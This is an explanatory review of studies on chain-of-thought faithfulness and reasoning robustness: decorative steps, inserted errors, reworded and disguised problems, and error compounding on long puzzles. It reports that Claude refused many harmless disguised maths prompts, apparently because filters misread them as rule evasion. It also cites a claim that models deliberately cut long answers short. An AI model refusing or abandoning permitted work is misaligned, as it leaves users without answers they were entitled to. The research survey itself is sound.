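Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. These figures come from a revision that covers newer models, and they match the 30% to 60% that Quanta Magazine reports for steps with minimal effect. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations,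 but some were checks that looked careful. In one example, the model's check was correct, but its final answer was still the wrong one that followed from the altered numbers before the check.

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's chains, accuracy barely fell, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains with the low-scoring half removed. Its chains on MATH became a third shorter, 488 tokens instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. So a large part of a chain can be unnecessary, while the answer depends mostly on a few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, only 6.4% of steps on a harder competition scored above 0.3.

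### Inserting errors

If the written steps produce the answer, a wrong step should produce a wrong answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems, once with the partial solution intact and once with it changed. They tested five kinds of change on 100 problems each. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each kind. A minus sign means accuracy rose, and differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

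| Model | False equation | Different units | False claim credited to the problem's author | Steps left out | Irrelevant steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all 13 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

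The units column probably overstates the damage. Some of the questions don't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds instead of minutes could be correct and still be marked wrong. The false equations are more informative. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini received the line 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 buttons instead of 28. This mistake is good evidence that the model's answer came from the written steps.

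von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on their own chains. They used 600 olympiad problems that all nine could solve, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They interrupted each chain at one of five points, made one of seven changes and let the model continue from there, eight times per change:

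- Two harmless changes: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole chain so far.
- Two kinds of noise: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three misleading changes: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

Nearly all the models recovered from nearly every disruption, where recovery means that at least five of the eight continuations ended with the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

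Llama 3.1 8B scored 35 points lower after a single false equation, while a reasoning model of the same size, built by training Llama on R1's output, was among the models that mostly recovered. This suggests training on long chains of reasoning matters as well as size. But the problems and set-ups differed, and Aravindan and Kejriwal's models were finishing someone else's solution.

Models use extra text to recover. In eight of the nine models, inserting a wrong step made the chain of reasoning 9% to 32% longer, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made it 53% to 665% longer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in both cases. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so the error can't explain the increase.

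Paraphrasing the chain lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it introduced no errors. In an untouched chain, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning ("wait", "let me check"). The paraphrase removed most of these, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in under 8% of sentences. Most of their chains also became shorter, by about 60% in three of the models. The wording of a chain can therefore affect the answer even when its content is the same. Adding the word "Wait" after a change helped most when the change was an unrelated opening. On logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the unrelated opening came early in the chain, but by only about one point after a wrong step.

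### Did the model ignore the error or repair it?

Counting how often a model gets the right answer after an error is inserted into its chain of reasoning doesn't show whether the chain produced the answer. The model may have ignored the faulty step, in which case the answer came from somewhere else, or it may have detected the error and corrected it, in which case the model was using the chain.

Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples show how differently models can continue after an error. After the line 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and recalculated 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes and also got 33, but it never identified the error. In the chains that Phan and colleagues altered, however, R1 often reached the right answer without writing any correction.

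Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted recoveries by hand according to whether the model acknowledged the error. When they made the errors more conspicuous, by adding 101 to a number instead of 1, all three models recovered more often. In GPT-4, acknowledged recoveries increased and silent ones decreased, while in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B most of the increase was in silent recoveries. Because the two kinds of recovery responded differently to the same change, Yee and colleagues argue that different mechanisms produce them. However, counting every silent recovery as unfaithful seems too harsh, since it would misclassify Mistral Large's recalculation.

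A better design would combine several measurements on the same altered chain. Take the duck-egg chain with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6, which leads to 20 dollars:

1. Make the model answer immediately after the false sum. An answer of 20 means that it used the step, and 18 means that it did not rely on it.
2. Let the model continue freely from the same point. If it answered 20 when interrupted but now writes a correction and reaches 18, the written correction did the work.
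3. Ask what answer follows from the chain as it stands. If the model can say 20 here but gives 18 as its own answer, it can follow the altered reasoning and has set it aside.

Zhao and colleagues base their scores on the model's immediate answer, so the model cannot write a correction first. Their low scores are therefore harder to attribute to error correction than the unchanged answers in the other studies, although a model could still correct a number internally.

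In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Saffarini asked eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models for two separate answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. The study used 30 problems and four kinds of corruption. In roughly a fifth of trials, the model's answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. Saffarini counts 56.1% of trials as faithful overall, with 67% to 69% for the newest models and 35% to 42% for the smallest.

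When asked whether a corrupted chain contained an error, these models found one only 1.5% of the time without a hint and 4.1% with one. If they couldn't detect the errors, deliberate repair is unlikely to explain why their answers didn't change. But when the chain was presented as a template of numbered steps, apparent detection rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to the models spotting the altered text. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, doubt rose sharply just after most of the inserted changes and fell back within about five sentences, so those models did respond to errors in their own chains as they reasoned.

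Zhao and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models. They compared the internal values that a model calculates for high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and used the difference to push a step towards one group or the other. In the 7-billion-parameter version of R1, they tested cases where the model had been ignoring an inserted error. A push towards the high-scoring group made it follow the error in 55% of these cases, compared with 4% for a random push. The opposite push corrected 56% of the answers that an error had made wrong, compared with 27% for a random push. At least in that model, ignoring a step appears to be a real internal condition and not only a label for answers that didn't change.

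### Problems too hard to answer at once

Written steps may seem to have no effect on the answer only because the test problems are too easy. A model that can do the duck-egg sum without writing anything will still get it right when a step is deleted, but it might fail if a step is deleted from a problem that it can't solve in one go. This explanation fits GPT-4o's errors on the two-operation TARN expressions, which disappeared once it wrote out the working. It also fits Basu and Chakraborty's figures for GSM8K, if each model's accuracy is compared with its dependence on individual steps.

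| Model | Accuracy (%) | Deletions that changed the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 4.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1 | 10.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.7 | 28.4 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 43 | 88.7 |

A missing step tends to affect a model's answer more when the model is less accurate on these problems. Part of this may be noise, because a model that is often wrong may also change its answer when asked the same question again. Having each model answer a second time with the full chain intact would show how much of the effect is noise.

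Zhao and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that chains matter more when a problem is hard for the model. If that were true, small models should have fewer decorative steps than large ones on the same problems, but on MATH they generally had more. Small models may repeat themselves more, which would add decorative steps even if the models depended heavily on the other steps. And in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained little from a better start. It recovered on 67.1% of problems when it continued a chain begun by the much stronger QwQ-32B, compared with 65.3% when it continued its own.

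Even when a chain of reasoning improves a model's answers, its content may not be the reason. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain, presumably because each extra token gives the model more calculation. It also reports a 2025 experiment at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. But extra calculation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini answered 27 buttons because of one wrong number in a chain of otherwise unchanged length. The same kind of change caused most of the accuracy loss that false equations produced in the small models.

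## What happens when the same problem is put in a different way?

Editing a model's reasoning chain can show whether its answer depends on the written steps, while editing the question shows whether the model can still solve a problem when it looks different. Researchers have changed problems in at least five ways, and the duck-egg problem can illustrate each.

| What changes | Example | Right answer |
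|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Maria's geese lay 20 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each | 26 |
| An irrelevant sentence | Two of the eggs that Janet sells are slightly smaller than the others | 18 |
| A familiar problem with a new answer | Janet gives the remaining eggs to a neighbour for nothing. How much does she make? | 0 |
| Order and formatting | "s'tenaJ skcud yal 61 sgge a yad", with the rest of the problem spelled backwards too | 18 |
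| Unrelated problems first | The same prompt contains three other problems to solve before this one | 18 |

A model can score lower on the altered version even if its reasoning isn't fragile. The new version may be harder to read or have more than one sensible answer, and the model may refuse to answer or run out of tokens.

### Names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems. The models' scores varied from set to set and were generally lower than on the original problems. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training text instead of reasoning.

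Some of this variation needs no such explanation. If a model has a probability p of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 100).

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so scores between 84% and 96% would be unremarkable even if the model were equally good at every version. The average over 50 sets is much more precise, but the score on the original problems comes from only one set of 100 and has an error of about 3 points. For any single model, a small drop from the original score is therefore weak evidence that it is worse at the new versions.

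New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a model fails after the numbers change, it is unclear whether the reasoning or the calculation went wrong.

Renaming the functions and variables in a computer program avoids this difficulty, because the program still does the same thing. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, asked 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict the output of short programs before and after replacing these names with generic placeholders. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points on synthetic programs, whose functions already had uninformative names, and by 8.2 points on human-written programs, which had descriptive names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the human-written programs fell by 16.8 points, from 73.8%. The models seem to have been guessing partly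 from the names, as a reader might guess what a function called "count_vowels" does without reading its code. These results come from tests in which the models had to answer directly, and they were more robust when they wrote out their reasoning.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* tested comparable changes on eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, as they worked through science problems in 3 to 13 turns. Replacing a technical term with an equivalent one cut accuracy by an average of 3.4 points early in the task and 9.6 points late in the task. Changing the units cut it by 3.7 points early and 10.9 points late. The drop caused by an equivalent term is better evidence of fragility, because a new term adds much less work than a late change of units, which the model has to reconcile with figures it has already calculated.

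The study's largest drops in accuracy came from false statements in the middle of a task. A single unsupported claim that one thing caused another cut accuracy by 87.7 points on average. But false information changes the problem, so this result shows how readily models accept bad information and shouldn't count as evidence that they fail when a problem is reworded.

### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, like the remark about the two small eggs, which a model might wrongly subtract. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, far too much to be due to chance.

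It's less clear what the models got wrong. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a solver who knows this might assume that the small eggs don't sell. A distractor clause therefore tests the solver's judgement about what the question-setter meant as well as their reasoning.

Later tests that added irrelevant material have mostly found smaller effects, though none of those below repeats the 2024 experiment exactly. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to logic puzzles given to the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Accuracy fell 3.9 points on code-breaking puzzles and 3.1 on seating puzzles, but rose 2.7 on family-relationship puzzles. Halder and colleagues speculate that the extra sentence may have disrupted a poor shortcut and forced better reasoning. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the test had only about 140 family puzzles and a 2.7-point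 rise is about four more correct answers.

Golikov and colleagues went much further by mixing the text of a second problem into the first, while telling the model which one to solve. They did this in three of their 13 rewrites. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 3% across all 13. Even if the three mixed versions caused the whole loss, its score would have fallen by an average of only about 13% on those three, unless other rewrites raised it. This shows that a large amount of irrelevant text need not greatly lower a strong model's score. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would pass the 2024 test, because ignoring irrelevant text is easier when the model is told which problem to solve.

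### Familiar puzzles with a new answer

A sound method still works after the changes described so far. Changing a famous puzzle, however, can make its well-known solution wrong, so that a model that has memorised the solution does worse than one that has never seen the puzzle. In 2026, Fascendini and colleagues found large drops in performance on altered riddles, but they tested the models with extended reasoning switched off.

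*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including reasoning models, on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants altered by hand to have different answers. The commercial models dated from October 2024 to May 2025. The best models were close to perfect on the originals, but on the variants human graders marked o3 right 59.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

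In one of the original puzzles, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. There are eight equally likely combinations of directions, and the ants avoid a collision only in the two where they all go the same way round, so the probability of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so they can't collide and the answer is 0, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

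The error may lie in the question, although this looks like a clear case of a remembered answer. The question's exact wording was that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which hardly makes sense. One of the models explicitly interpreted this as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable correction.

A puzzle about lions gives stronger evidence. A condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions have gone unfed for so long that they must be dead. One model chose the lions, and its stated reason was that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous after three days. That reason is false whatever answer the puzzle-setter wanted, because three days without food doesn't kill a lion.

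The grading rules may also have lowered the scores. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting any of its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and graders had to mark any other explanation wrong, even a plausible one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to allow fewer possible answers, but problems with the questions probably still account for some unknown share of the 40% that o3 missed.

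Bad questions can't account for most of the difference between models, though. The stronger model, o3, which is a reasoning model, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, so those variants were solvable. GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, saw a similar pattern outside logic and mathematics. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. The standard test is a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it while they are gone. The right answer is that the first person will look in the old place, because they hold a false belief about where the object is.

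de Haan and colleagues wrote new variants of such stories, each with a small change that should alter the answer. On ten of the 14 questions, Claude scored full marks with its reasoning switched on, and the equivalent of seven out of ten with it off. The other four questions defeated nearly every model, with or without reasoning. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it on the suitcase as soon as he comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

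With so few stories, the scores are only a rough guide. But Claude's explanation follows the remembered pattern, which shows that a chain of thought can repeat the familiar solution as easily as correct it. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

### Order, typos and spacing

Changing the order of sentences can alter a problem. If "she sells the rest" comes before the muffins in the duck-egg problem, a reader could reasonably conclude that Janet sells 13 eggs. Logic puzzles are better for testing the effect of sentence order, because their clues usually hold in any order.

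Halder and colleagues shuffled the clues in puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on puzzles about seating arrangements. Halder and colleagues call this a significant drop, but a score on about 140 family puzzles has a standard error of around 4 points, so chance could account for much of either change. The model also had only 8,192 tokens for its reasoning. In another part of the study, the same limit cut it off in 55% of attempts to choose between a right and a wrong answer, so unfinished reasoning may partly explain the low scores on seating puzzles.

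Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested smaller changes on a much larger scale. They took six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning and made four kinds of change to the questions:

- Word-level changes, such as typos, missing minor words, and words that run together or have extra spaces.
- Padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question.
- Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
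- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

A model judge and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to solve them. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
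| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical typo or line break. They also slightly overstate the worst cases themselves, because Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. Typos and spacing changes still clearly hurt every model, while paraphrasing had almost no effect on most of them, although it changes far more of the text. Paraphrasing may have done so little harm because GPT-4o put the questions into the kind of standard language that models handle best.

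Since a drop in average accuracy is a net figure, Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

If a model answers a share p of a question's wordings correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). If the model gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording, this variance is zero for every question, so none of the variation in its results comes from wording. If it gets every question right in exactly half of the wordings, all of the variation comes from wording.

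Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because with only one run per question, the method can't separate the effect of wording from random changes in a model's answers. They also don't measure how unreliable a model is, since a model that got every question right in 95% of wordings would rarely make mistakes but would still have a share of 100%.

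A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A lead of a point or two on a standard test may therefore depend on how the test formats its questions.

### Thirteen reversible rewrites

Golikov and colleagues wanted a perturbation that left the mathematics completely untouched. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest, and disguised the text in 13 ways that a simple program can undo exactly:

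- Substitution: "not not" before numbers and adjectives, words replaced by their opposites, or terms wrapped in meaningless labels. The last two come with a key.
- Mixing: a second problem alternates with the real one by line, by word or by character.
- Reversal: the sentences run in reverse order, or the words do, or the letters within each word do.
- Grids: the text runs in a zigzag over several rows, around the edge of a rectangle, back and forth along rows, or down and up columns.

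The prompt described the disguise and included an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it, except for double negatives, which need no explanation. Each commercial model attempted every problem eight times, and each open-weight model 16 times.

Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B, 53% for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron-7B, and up to 54% across the five open-weight models. All the models handled substitutions fairly well, but the open-weight models did badly on reversals and grids.

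Golikov and colleagues interpret the open-weight results as a sign that the models' reasoning depends on standard formatting. But a wrong answer in these results can have at least three other causes.

**Decoding.** Scattering the letters of a word turns it into many unfamiliar tokens, which the model must put back together before it can start the mathematics. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 0% when the disguise broke words into single characters, as the character-by-character mix and the zigzag do. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran back and forth along the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the 34-point difference must come from recovering the text or from the effort this took.

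Claude declined to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters, and Golikov and colleagues attribute its drop in performance to these refusals rather than to bad reasoning. They suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the disguised text as an attempt to get around Claude's rules, but they did not test this. A refusal is no more useful than a mistake to someone who needs an answer, but it doesn't show how well Claude would have reasoned.

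An attempt counted as a failure if it reached 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on text laid out around a rectangle and got nothing right, so many of its attempts must have come close to the limit or hit it. A higher limit might not have helped, because the model often looped unproductively. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on text laid out in columns and got about 1% right, so the limit probably wasn't its main problem.

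A researcher could separate decoding from reasoning by having the model first write out the decoded problem, which a program could compare with the original. Suppose a model correctly decodes 20% of the problems and solves 90% of those. Its overall score of 18% would look like poor reasoning, although nearly all its failures would come from decoding.

The claim that the disguises are trivial for people also needs testing. Golikov and colleagues designed them so that someone could decode them with pen and paper, but a person decoding a page of scattered letters might still be slow or make mistakes.

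### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues removed decoding in their second experiment. They gave the models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last, so a model had all its reasoning about the earlier problems in its context when it reached the last one. They raised the limit to 128,000 tokens and accepted a correct answer even if the model gave its answers out of order.

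All five open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems came before it. The commercial models were less affected, but because of cost, Golikov and colleagues tested them only with a single problem and with four.

This is cleaner evidence of fragility than the disguised text, because the last problem is unchanged. A person who has solved three problems can take a fresh sheet of paper for the fourth and set the earlier working aside, whereas a language model calculates each new token from text that still includes all of it.

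Golikov and colleagues checked whether the old working interfered by measuring attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when producing the next one. They measured it in three of the open-weight models as each solved a fourth problem. In the middle and later stages of the calculation, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the three earlier problems and their solutions. The researchers call this attention dilution and argue that models need a way to clear their working between steps.

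The weights show that the earlier text entered the calculation, but not that it caused the mistakes. Accuracy might also fall because the model does less reasoning on the last of several problems, or because it reaches the token limit before finishing, which counts as a failure. Blocking the model's access to the earlier solutions while it worked on the last problem would test directly whether they interfere. If accuracy recovered, interference would be the likely cause.

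### The gap between closed and open-weight models

On the disguised problems, GPT-5.4's average loss was 3% and Nemotron-7B's was 53%. This gap doesn't establish that closed commercial models in general reason more robustly than open-weight ones, because the models also differ in age, and probably in size and training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from 2026, while the five open-weight models date from 2025 and have at most 120 billion parameters.

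The gap between open-weight and closed models can disappear when the open-weight model is newer. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, changes to terms, units, symbols and stated conditions cut the accuracy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 9.0 points on average. The drops for the closed models were 11.9 points for GPT-5.6, 10.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.3 for Claude Opus 5. In *Phantom Recall*, the small open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B solved 49.7% of the altered puzzles, compared with 29.5% for the closed GPT-4o, although an automatic judge marked Qwen's answers and people marked GPT-4o's.

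The gap also depends on how much reasoning a model does. In *Brittlebench*, typos and spacing hurt GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as they hurt the open-weight models, but the models had to answer with the letter of an option, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude write a chain of thought, its accuracy rose, but the most damaging word-level changes still lowered it by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the chain of thought.

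This evidence therefore doesn't show that language models in general reason in a brittle way, or that the strongest ones don't. A 7-billion-parameter model's zero accuracy on text around a rectangle is very weak evidence about GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average loss was a modest 8%, but that average includes a grid on which it failed about a third of the time. It solved nearly all the same problems when the text ran in the other direction.

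## Why does accuracy fall as a task gets longer?

Lengthening a problem gives a model more chances to go wrong, even if no step is harder than the ones before, whereas rewording it leaves the amount of work roughly the same. How steeply accuracy should fall depends on how often single steps fail, whether one failure makes another more likely, and whether the model can correct its mistakes.

### How errors compound

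Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened on the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the probability of getting all of them right is

probability of success = p^n.

A model that gets 99% of steps right then completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the same task 90% of the time. Solving the formula for n gives the longest task that the model completes with a success rate of s:

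n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

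Correcting a mistake helps as much as avoiding it. A model that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of them leaves errors on only 0.1% of steps (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). This raises its success rate on the 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

Each assumption behind the formula can fail:

- Accuracy can change during a task. Several models did worse on a problem when they had already solved others in the same prompt.
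- Errors can come in clusters. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in half of its attempts, because it has understood a rule, and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks.
- An error need not ruin the result. Most of the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from an inserted wrong step.
- The number of steps isn't fixed. A solver may find a shorter route, or write a program for the repetitive part.

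Multiplication was an early test case. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine products of single digits, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that models such as GPT-4 did much worse as the numbers got longer. They argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training text, and that errors would compound as problems grew. Those models had no training in long reasoning chains, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers soon made the same argument about reasoning models.

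### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
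| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given layout, moving only the top blocks | Depends on the layout |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

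On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest. Reasoning chains grew longer as the puzzles grew, but unexpectedly became shorter again near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were far below the token limit. This shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini and least in Claude.

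Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and had trouble carrying out exact procedures.

A collapse in accuracy on longer tasks is, on its own, weak evidence that a model makes more errors per step. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success if the error rate per move stays the same. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

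But Claude's accuracy fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, accuracy at a constant error rate would be 66% with eight disks, but almost none of the solutions in Claude's reasoning chains were right with eight or more. The first mistake should also come at about the same point in any large puzzle if the error rate is constant, but Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

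Length also does not explain why accuracy differs between puzzles. Claude could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and its solutions were valid only up to about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had less chance to learn this puzzle because examples of it are rarer on the web.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed most of these failures on the design of the tests. Lawsen was plainly right to object that Shojaee and colleagues marked every attempt at River Crossing with six or more pairs as a failure, since those versions have no solution when the boat holds only three. The scores for those sizes are therefore meaningless, but Claude's failure with three pairs still counts because that version has a solution.

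Lawsen also argues that models cut long answers short on purpose. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model described the pattern of moves and then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain some of the shrinking chains. Lawsen concedes that the token limit alone can't explain the collapse. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for the full solution with 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine disks. Stopping early also wouldn't explain a wrong move in the middle of a list.

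Lawsen then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens and were highly accurate, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely. They may have recalled the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise, but they could still state the general method. This result and Apple's finding that supplying the method didn't help suggest that the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was in carrying out the moves.

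This distinction matters less in practice when a model can run its own code, because the computer then carries out the moves. Researchers have also had models complete a million-step task by having several runs vote on each step. Neither Apple nor Lawsen asked people to write out hundreds of moves without a mistake, so their work provides no human score to compare with the models' scores.

### Following a plan for many steps

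In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this difficulty with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total after those two words is 7.

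The first experiment tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, a model would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its attempts, so accuracy per turn must have been falling.

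Sinha and colleagues tested two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. They replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the invented answers were correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 must have come from length. The smaller models did lose accuracy, but very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 stayed nearly perfect. Even the large models made more mistakes as the number of errors in the history increased.

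Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of errors with another error. They contrast this with people, who usually improve at a task with practice, but their experiments tested only models.

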